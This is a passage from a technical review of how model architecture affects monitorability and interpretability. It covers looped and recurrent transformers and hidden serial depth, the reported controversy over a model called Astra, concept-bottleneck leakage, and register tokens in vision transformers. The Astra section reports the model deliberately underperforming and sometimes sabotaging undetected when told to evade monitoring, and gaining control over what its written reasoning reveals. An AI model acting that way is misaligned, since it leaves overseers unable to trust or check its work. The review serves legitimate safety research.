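Even when a model's intermediate tokens are readable, it can be hard to follow how the model reached its answer. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give its answer before its reasoning. It initially favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text doesn't show this change. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text omits a digit that the calculation needed. Saving every revision would reveal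 the 3, but would give a reviewer many times as much to read.

### What looser designs gain

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running a 60-layer model twice gives it the depth of a 120-layer model without adding weights. *T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that looping has improved reasoning, but that each extra loop increases the computation needed for every token.

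If only text links one token to the next, a limited number of loops adds a limited amount of opaque depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a small change can remove this limit. If all the loops share one store of keys and values, an early loop at one token can read what a late loop computed at the previous token. Opaque depth then grows with every token, and counting the loops would not reveal this growth.

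Cai and colleagues' own design sends a state from the middle of the network back to an earlier layer at the next token. They added this connection to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on grade-school problems, compared with 35.8% for a copy trained the same way without the connection. On harder problems it scored 18.0% instead of 12.8%. Each token took at most about 8% more computation. The connection often worked better when it spanned only about a fifth of the layers, but even a six-layer loop in a 30-layer model creates a chain of computation 6,024 layers deep over 1,000 tokens.

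Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer returns the whole state of the top layer along with the written token:

input at the next token = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the top layer's state, e is the list of numbers that represents the written token, and W_H and W_G are learned weights. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. The table compares models with 1 billion parameters after training to follow instructions.

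| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion training tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion | Ordinary, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The full-bandwidth model needed about 1.5 times as much computation in its main training as the ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, and it processed each prompt twice. But it beat the model trained on 1 trillion tokens in three of the four tests. Before instruction training, it also tended to write shorter solutions, as expected if it kept some intermediate results in its internal state.

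Wang and colleagues argue that their design does not add depth in the usual sense, because an ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also runs its layers 1,000 times in sequence. They count all the computation, while opaque serial depth counts only the part between readable points. In their design, the model still writes text, but its internal state bypasses that text.

The model apparently made little use of this bypass for long hidden chains of computation. The researchers tried to reconstruct its internal states from four finished solutions, averaging 420 tokens, by running the text through the model several times and giving each run the states from the one before. After three runs, which amount to only 90 layers in sequence for this 30-layer model, the reconstructed states led to the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. But the model was small and had trained with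 at most three such runs and without reinforcement learning. A larger model with stronger rewards for correct answers might learn to use much more of the available depth.

The feedback can also be switched off. Without it, the same model scored 68.1% on grade-school mathematics, almost the same as the ordinary model. A developer could therefore use the faster mode with feedback for routine work and the text-only mode where monitoring matters more, although a developer who cared only about performance would leave the feedback on.

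### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought this trade-off to wide attention. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the publication that the model used recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that people are worried because a model that can do more thinking internally has less need to write notes that people can check.

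Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture and predicted that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

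If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far less deep than designs that feed their state back at every token, which multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. The figure is still hard to interpret, because GPT-4's architecture is not public and OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. At the rate open models have been growing deeper, even a doubling would normally take several years.

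Several experts told Kahn that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

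OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, acknowledging that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk might mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

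OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in its longer technical document, which The Stack quotes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The safety overview does not mention the architecture, so the two documents do not settle whether recurrence caused the decrease. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may well have contributed.

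### Unwritten reasoning without much extra depth

In the AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on monitoring, Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student nearly seven times as long as those earlier models could manage. It is not obvious that making a model two or three times as deep would improve it that much, although minutes of human work do not measure sequential steps. Either a little extra depth helps a great deal or other changes contributed.

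In November, Pachocki and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. They found that some architectural changes improve how well a model reasons without writing out steps, in addition to the effect of better text prediction described earlier. A model that predicts text better may have learned to do more useful work in each layer.

They also measured how well models could control what their written reasoning revealed. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase this control. It appears to have risen sharply in Astra. Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of it, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as their intelligence increases.

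Limiting a model's depth prevents it from taking thousands of hidden steps in a row, but its reasoning can still become less legible. Models of the same depth can need less writing each year and gain more control over what they do write. A designer who relies on the limit should retest how much the model can do without writing whenever its initial training improves, even if the architecture stays the same.

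### Whether the limit can survive competition

Designs that loosen the limit offer commercial benefits. The full-bandwidth results suggest that a company could match models trained on much more text. Kahn notes that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when customers are complaining about cost. Hashim similarly notes that the technique can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

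Developers have probably kept the limit until now because it saved money. When only text returns to the bottom layer, they can train on every position of a known text at once. When internal states are fed back too, the model has to process the positions one after another. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by running whole texts through the model two or three times, and only late in training. Cai and colleagues use a similar shortcut. As such methods improve, developers who keep the limit for safety will no longer save money by doing so.

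Some factors still favor readable reasoning. Engels and colleagues argue that models become very good at reasoning in human language during their initial training, so getting them to reason in another form may take a lot of further training. Readable reasoning also helps developers find faults in their own models. The published gains from state feedback come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the gains might be smaller in much larger models.

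Voluntary restraint still looks fragile, because a company that keeps the limit bears the full disadvantage, while much of the benefit depends on its competitors doing the same. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability, yet OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days later, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The limit seems more likely to weaken by a few loops at a time than through a sudden switch to hidden reasoning, since each small increase can look harmless compared with the last.

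### Asking developers to disclose depth

Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and report their models' depth. This would take little work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' free calculator estimates depth in a few seconds, compared with several hours by hand, and its estimates are only about 28% higher than their hand-calculated figures. It needs a model's architecture but not its trained weights, so a company could commit to a maximum depth before spending money on training.

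The main practical objection to reporting depth is secrecy, because depth reveals something about a model's design. Companies could reveal less by reporting depth as a multiple of that of a model whose architecture is public, measuring both the same way. "Twice Gemma 3 27B" would tell outsiders more than "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If a model can vary its number of loops, the figure should be based on the maximum it uses in practice. Companies could show the details behind any exceptions, such as DeepSeek's rescaling procedure, only to an independent evaluator.

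Disclosing a model's depth would show regulators and competitors whether anyone was breaking a shared limit, provided someone could check the figures. It can't remove the incentive to build deeper models, and a company could advertise depth as a strength. Europe already has a channel for related information. Constantin says that under the EU's code of practice, the request to report monitorability becomes a filing to the AI Office.

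Developers would have to report depth alongside a measure of what the model can do without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading companies to publish, as OpenAI has, how this ability changes with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. With both figures, an outsider could better guess why a model had become harder to monitor. If the model could do more without writing but its depth had not changed, training would be the main cause, and a stricter limit on depth would not make the model as easy to monitor as before.

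## Concept layers and selected inputs that carry hidden information

Limiting a model's depth makes it write often but doesn't determine what the writing means. With a concept layer, designers set the meanings in advance by choosing a list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and the model has to make its decision from its scores for those concepts. But the scores are numbers, which can carry information beyond the concepts they are labeled with, much as ordinary-looking text can carry a code. Systems that select a few parts of an input and decide from those alone have a similar problem, because the choice of parts can convey the answer.

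### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept detector gives each concept on the list a score based on the input, usually a probability. The decision part then predicts the label from these scores alone. It is often linear, so a person can see how much each concept added to the result.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the detector learns to predict the true concept values, and the decision part learns to predict the label from those true values. In sequential training, the decision part learns from the detector's scores instead. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising:

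λ × concept error + label error

Here λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy. If λ is zero, the concept names mean nothing and the model is an ordinary network.

A person who spots a wrong concept can correct it, and the prediction may change. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pictures of cartoon robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. With the right list of concepts, a concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, compared with 88% for an unrestricted network. When the researchers supplied true concept values for the robots whose predictions seemed most likely to change, its accuracy rose to 92.0%.

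A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but corrections based on the expert's answers recovered 42% of the possible gain, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model was guessing whether the robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

Concept layers can increase capability when the concepts match the structure of the task. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could leave a board to a person, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. The concept bottleneck model decided 79.8% of the boards, compared with 2.6% for the unrestricted network.

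Developers now build language-model systems in the same way. A model answers a fixed set of questions, for example about an action an agent is about to take, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. The questions are the concepts, so the problems below can affect these systems too.

### A score that gives away the species

Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of bird, both of which have wings. Its score for "has wings" is 0.90 for every bird of one species and 0.93 for every bird of the other. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept is 100% accurate. But the decision part can identify the species from this score alone, and a person reading "has wings: 0.93" would not realize this.

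Parisini and colleagues define this as concepts-task leakage, or task leakage for short: a predicted concept carries more information about the label than its true value does. For concept i, they measure it as:

task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score and y is the label. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the label. In the example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value is always "yes", so it provides 0 bits about the label, while the score provides 1 bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum.

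Leakage between concepts means that the predicted values of two concepts reveal more about each other than their true values do. If the "has wings" score is also slightly higher for birds with hooked beaks, it will still reflect the old beak score after a person corrects that score. This duplication may help the model, because it can still predict the label if it gets one of the two concepts wrong.

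Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal either problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the labels correctly. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as a decision part trained on true values, while the other fell 30.1 percentage points short. The second model's decision part had relied on information in the scores that the true values did not contain.

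### Why training produces leakage

Joint training encourages leakage. In the bird example, lowering one species' score from 0.93 to 0.90 increases the usual measure of concept error by ln(0.93/0.90), or about 0.03, for those birds. Telling the two species apart reduces the label error by up to ln 2, or about 0.69. Unless λ is very large, this reduction is many times the weighted increase in concept error.

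In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ exceeded about 10, the models began to learn the task badly or leak more. Scores with an unlimited range leaked more than probabilities did.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. Training can make the "aggressive tumour" score also carry signs of spread, and a doctor who corrects that score will unknowingly change the model's information about spread. When the researchers removed concepts from five datasets, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

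A decision part that is too simple has a similar effect. Designers like linear ones because people can follow them, but some labels depend on combinations of concepts that no linear formula can express. The detector then learns to work out part of the combination itself and store the result in the scores, which moves some of the reasoning into the detector, where nobody can read it. This happened in 7 of 9 comparisons.

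### Tests for leakage

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested whether the concept layer works even when its labels are meaningless. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a lorry might have the concepts of a frog, but kept the correct class labels, then retrained each model. If a model's decisions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

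On a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, random guessing scores 1%. A model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%, as did Park's design. A model that represents the links between concepts with a bell-curve distribution scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept labels from a network that matches images with text, scored 65.3%, almost as high as its score with the correct labels. This model has hundreds of concept scores, each of which can take any value. Together, these scores probably keep most of the information its image network extracts, whatever the concepts are called.

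The label-free method normally discards concepts that it has learned badly, but Park had to switch this step off because it would have removed all of them. The result therefore shows how much information such a layer can carry, not how much a properly trained one does carry. A second test, on correctly labelled images in 10 classes, supports the same conclusion. Setting 50 of the 143 concepts to their true values raised the yes-or-no model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

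Another test is to predict the label from the concepts that should be least useful for it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information about the label that the true values don't. They repeat this with one more concept each time and average the second classifier's advantage, counting it as zero when it does worse. In their illustration, a model classifies celebrities as male or female, and its concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

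Debole and colleagues applied this and other measures to three kinds of model that learn their concepts from image-and-text networks. The models often predicted the right label from poor concepts. High concept accuracy did not reliably mean the concepts were good in other respects.

Tests that take one concept at a time can miss information spread over several. Two scores may each look random but together reveal the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore estimate how much all the scores together reveal about the label beyond what the true concept values reveal. They train one classifier on the true values and another on both the true values and the scores, then compare their uncertainty. In simulations, the estimate generally rose and fell with the amount of leakage they had built in. It was sometimes negative, which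 is impossible for the real quantity, so small differences are unreliable when data is limited.

### How the architectures compare

In the simplest check for hidden information, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of a model's concept predictions to yes or no and fed it back as though a person had supplied it. Rounding doesn't change what any concept means, so a model that relies only on the concepts should make the same decision as before.

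They ran this check on four architectures that had learned the robot task from an imperfect list of concepts, and calculated both kinds of leakage. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where the researchers intervened.

| Architecture | What the decision uses | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts | Effect of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | One value per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
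| Concept embedding | A list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | A list with random variation per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | The image itself, until someone corrects a concept | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image and reports the concepts alongside, so no information has to pass through the concept scores. A designer who compared the models only on leakage would choose the one model in the table whose decisions bypass the concepts completely. The model's accuracy fell when it received its own concept answers because it then had to use them.

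The first row is misleading in the opposite direction. The ordinary concept bottleneck had some leakage in its scores, but replacing them with its own rounded answers changed nothing, which suggests its decision part was not using the extra information. A leakage score measures only what the concept layer contains, so the designer still has to find out what the decision depends on. The scores also come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

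The check gave worse results for concepts that nobody had labelled by hand. A label-free model lost 11.3 points when it received its own answers and 14.7 when it received the true ones, so most of the loss came from removing the hidden information. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same pattern on images of skin lesions, where corrections improved the model trained on clinicians' concept labels and harmed the label-free one.

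Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models identified birds about as accurately with 90% of the concepts missing as with the full list, which is another reason to doubt these models. If removing most of a model's stated reasons barely affects its accuracy, its decisions probably rest on something else.

### When the choice of inputs gives away the answer

Instead of naming concepts, a designer can have one network, the selector, choose a few words or pixels, and a second network, the predictor, decide from those alone. The predictor also receives information about which parts the selector chose, so the content of those parts is not the complete evidence it appears to be.

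Images in a common set of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The choice of one pixel can convey log₂(784), or about 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. A selector that recognises the digit first can therefore choose one corner pixel for every image of a 3 and a different corner pixel for every image of a 7. The predictor can learn this code even though both pixels are always black. BagNet avoids the problem because it scores every patch of every image.

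Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Using data that included handwritten digits and chest X-rays, they studied methods that train the selector and the predictor together. These methods seemed to select good evidence when tested with their own predictors. The researchers then trained a separate predictor on randomly chosen parts of each input. A random choice reveals nothing about the label, so this predictor could learn only from the parts' content. It did much worse on selections that had encoded the answer, which revealed the encoding. The researchers also trained a selector to work with such a predictor from the start, and its selections did better on this test and in an evaluation by radiologists.

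Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, showed that the separate predictor can still be fooled. For example, a form might have two boxes, each containing "yes" or "no" at random, and a heading that specifies which box holds the answer. A selector reads the heading and shows only that box. If the box contains "yes", someone who doesn't know how the selector chose it should put the chance that the answer is "yes" at 75%, because half the time this box holds the answer, and otherwise the other box still contains "yes" half the time. Someone who knows the selector's rule can be certain, because the choice of box reveals what the heading specified even though the heading isn't shown.

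A predictor trained on random parts would not expose this. It would predict "yes" whenever it received a "yes", and would be right every time, because the selector shows the box that matches the answer. A selection that showed what the answer was based on would have to include the heading.

Puli and colleagues define encoding as occurring when the label still depends on which parts the selector chose, even after accounting for what those parts contain. They propose a score that subtracts an estimate of this dependence, so that selections without encoding rank above those with it. The score can help a designer compare selectors, but it does not stop a selector from encoding. When the researchers asked a language model to explain the sentiment of a text and told it not to encode the answer, its explanations still encoded it.

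### Closing the extra routes

Rounding every concept score to yes or no removes differences like the one between 0.90 and 0.93. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage by construction if it combines rounding with independent training. But Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that even yes-or-no concepts leak, though less.

Rounding each concept to yes or no still leaves room for a hidden code. A list of 112 yes-or-no concepts can carry up to 112 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes about 7.6, so the concept detector could encode the species in a pattern of wrong answers. Training the detector and the decision part independently removes the incentive, because the detector is never trained on errors in the species prediction. The decision part is trained only on true concept values, so it never learns to interpret such a pattern.

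Rounding can lower accuracy only slightly. In Park's experiments, switching from probabilities to yes-or-no concepts lowered it from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, from 69.6% to 68.8% on photographs in 10 classes, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on photographs in 100 classes.

Park's own model keeps yes-or-no concepts and recovers this loss by learning typical combinations of them, such as "black wings and a black body", and estimating how likely each combination is for a given image. Correcting one concept makes the combinations that agree with it more likely, which updates all the other concepts. The model scored 72.4%, 71.5% and 40.0% on the three datasets. After five corrections, it identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary model with yes-or-no concepts. The 96.9% figure overstates how well the method works, because the standard version of this dataset assigns the same concepts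 to every bird of a species. The true values therefore identify the species even when a feature is not visible in the photograph.

Accuracy drops much more when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking whether the list is complete before building anything, by training several decision parts on the true concept values. When they removed a large share of the bird concepts, the true values of the rest gave only 83.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full list. If a flexible decision part can't reach the accuracy the task needs from the true values, a concept layer that passes on only those concepts can't either. The designer then has to add concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let other information through.

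Some designers add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that go to the decision part along with the concepts. This at least shows where the extra information travels. But if the channel is wide and training doesn't discourage its use, the decision part can ignore the concepts. Parisini and colleagues note that there is still no general way to interpret what such a channel carries in high-risk uses.

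### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argued that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, so people will not use it.

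Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first is that the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here Y is the label, X is the input, C is the list of true concept values and R is the extra information the model passes on. The two sides measure how much R and X reveal about the label to someone who already has the concepts. The second condition is that the information about each concept stays in a known place, so that correcting the concept changes only that information.

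To encourage this, training also penalizes the label error the model makes when every concept is set to its true value. The decision part then has to work well with corrected concepts, and the rest of the model has to supply only the information they lack. For concept embedding models, this penalty added about 10% to training time.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird images, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with independent training and no side channel identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with a side channel of 500 numbers and the new penalty identified 73.3%, and correcting its concepts improved its predictions. The two models detected the concepts about equally well and seemed to use them in the same way. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two training runs of the model without a side channel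 shared 4.5, so the difference was no larger than chance. When trained without the penalty, the model with the side channel shared only 2.0 with the model that had none.

This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage, but weaker evidence that people can follow the model. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of smaller ones can add up to more. The 25.7-point gain in accuracy must also come from information outside the 22 concepts, and nobody has identified that information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage could at best offer the same partial explanation with lower accuracy.

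Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the designer wants to claim. A controlled side channel is compatible with the claim that an expert can improve the model's decisions by correcting its concepts. But a designer cannot claim that no unlisted feature, such as a patient's sex, affected the decision if the model has any side channel. A model without leakage may be wrong more often, but its decision depends only on the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts or fail under new conditions, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

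The robot experiments suggest that leakage is least dependable in unfamiliar cases. In the tests with the imperfect list of concepts, 40% of the robots had kinds of feet that were absent from the training data. Leakage helped, as the concept embedding model scored 85.8% before any corrections, against 77.6% for the ordinary concept bottleneck. But even with perfect corrections, none of the leaky models beat the unrestricted network. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the embeddings contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the decision part had not learned to use.

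### Guide Labs' language model

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with concept layers, claims that the restriction lowers performance by only a small, fixed amount at 8 billion parameters. If that is right, concept layers could be practical for far larger models than the image classifiers above. The claim is the company's own, and it depends on which unrestricted models it chose for comparison.

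According to the company, information reaches each output token of its model Steerling-8B by three routes. Some passes through concepts that people named in advance, some through concepts that the model found during training and people have to interpret afterwards, and the rest through a residual channel. The small loss in performance therefore applies to a model with this side channel, and does not show that named concepts alone would be enough.

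Guide Labs reports that most of the contribution to the output comes through the concepts rather than the residual. That is an average, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the residual could still decide which one the model picks. The concept scores can also leak hidden information, as they do in image models. To find out how much the named concepts explain, an evaluator could switch off the residual and the discovered concepts, round the remaining scores, and measure how often the model's output changes on tasks where people plan to rely on its explanations.

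## Network parts that pass on what the design tried to keep apart

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, and parts of other networks can mislead people in the same way. In large image models, a list of numbers meant to describe a patch of sky may instead describe the whole photograph. In a language model built to have readable neurons, a later step restored much of what the design had suppressed.

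### Background patches that describe the whole image

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one token, or list of numbers, for each. It also has a global token, usually called the class token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information for the model's overall description. Information can pass between any two tokens, so a patch token is tied to its patch only by its starting values. People still treat patch tokens as local when they use them to outline objects or draw attention maps, which show how much weight the global token puts on each patch.

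Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated why a method for finding objects worked poorly with Meta's image model DINOv2 but well with the earlier DINO. About 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had a norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared numbers) roughly ten times the normal size. Most of these tokens belonged to plain background patches that looked much like their neighbours.

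To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an oversized one. They identified aircraft correctly 17.1% of the time from ordinary tokens and 79.1% of the time from oversized ones, not far below the 87.3% they achieved from the global token. According to the researchers, the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

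Oversized tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after about a third of training. Someone who tested only a small model, or a large one early in training, would have missed them.

The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The model can use them as working space, and the program discards them at the end. With four registers, the oversized patch tokens disappeared and DINOv2's attention maps became cleaner. Its score on one object-finding benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. But the object-finding score of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

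### Clean attention maps that mislead

An attention map shows how the global token divides its attention among the patches, but not how much attention the patches receive in total. If the registers receive 90% of the attention and the patches share the remaining 10%, the map can look the same as if the patches had received all of it.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, computed the last attention layer's output from the patches alone and from the registers alone, and compared each with the normal output. The patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the two smaller DINOv2 models, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches alone did.

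For one photograph with a clean attention map, the similarity between the patch-only output and the normal output was −0.0092 on a scale from −1 to 1. The map showed where the patch contribution came from, but that contribution had almost no similarity to the normal output. The mismatch was smaller for other images.

Leaving out the registers does not solve the problem. Each layer adds the global token's previous state to the information the token has just taken in, and in the largest model without registers, this previous state dominated the final output. Lappe and Giese recommend building models with neither registers nor a global token in the hidden layers, and finding other ways to prevent the patch tokens from storing global information. They did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

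### What the oversized tokens contain

Lappe and Giese found that the largest register had an average similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few enormous entries accounted for nearly all of that similarity. A normalisation step shrinks those entries before attention uses the token, so smaller entries that differ between images can still have an effect. The register may therefore carry information about a particular image, although another team had argued that oversized tokens carry none because they are nearly identical from one image to the next.

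A register's size is a poor guide to what it contains. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the largest registers of an image-generating model were only about 2% accurate, compared with about 90% for some smaller registers.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* that the largest patch tokens in a small DINOv2 model mostly reflected texture and background. Deleting those tokens' five most active features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by only 0.31%, while doing the same to the registers of a companion model reduced it by 48.17%.

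This conflicts less with the 2023 study than it seems to. Darcet and colleagues found no oversized tokens in models this small, so Varma and colleagues, who simply took the largest 2.37% of tokens, may have examined something different. Their register result is also weak evidence about content, because deleting the five least active features did almost as much damage (47.05%).

### Blocking patches from reading the global token

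Registers give global information another place to be stored, but adding them does not show how that information reaches the patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) used 100 photographs to trace this information through the 24 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They looked for "rogue" tokens, which are background patches that received more attention from the global token in the last layer than any patch showing an object did.

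The rogue tokens first read heavily from the global token around layers 13 to 15, where up to 40% of their attention went to it. Their size rose sharply from about layer 17, and the global token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

This order suggests a cause but does not establish one, since some earlier change could have produced all three effects. Ma and colleagues therefore limited how much attention any patch could pay to the global token, in every layer, and shared out the excess among the other tokens:

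new weight on the global token = min(a, Ω)

new weight on token j = aⱼ × (1 − min(a, Ω)) / (1 − a)

Here a is the original weight on the global token, aⱼ is the original weight on token j, and Ω is the cap. If a patch puts 0.4 of its attention on the global token and 0.3 on each of two other patches, a cap of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45.

The researchers kept the model's weights, the images and the list of rogue tokens the same throughout:

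| Cap on reading the global token | Average size of rogue tokens | Average size of other background tokens | Share of the global token's attention going to rogue tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

Blocking the reading completely cut the rogue tokens' average size by 76% and the attention they received by 60%. The experiment did not directly change what the global token attended to, so the fall in attention must have resulted from the change in what the patches read. The effect grew steadily as the cap tightened. Other tokens also shrank slightly, so the excess size does not seem to have just moved to different patches.

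This is good evidence that reading the global token helps cause the abnormality in a trained model. It is not the only cause, because the rogue tokens were still more than twice the normal size when the reading was fully blocked. The cap also makes patches read more from one another, which could account for part of the change. Ma and colleagues altered models that were already trained, so they could not show whether a model trained with the block from the start would develop rogue tokens in some other way.

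Blocking cut the average token size from 478 to 53, close to normal, in the largest DINOv2 model, but only from 109 to 89 in OpenCLIP. Even so, OpenCLIP got better at labelling the objects in photographs patch by patch, and its score on one benchmark rose from 33.4 to 40.5. Reading the global token can apparently spoil a patch's local information without making its token much larger, so a developer who monitors only token size could miss the problem.

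With the block in place, patches can still receive information from every other patch. Their tokens describe their own surroundings better, but unlike in BagNet, distant pixels can affect them.

### Readable neurons and what normalisation brought back

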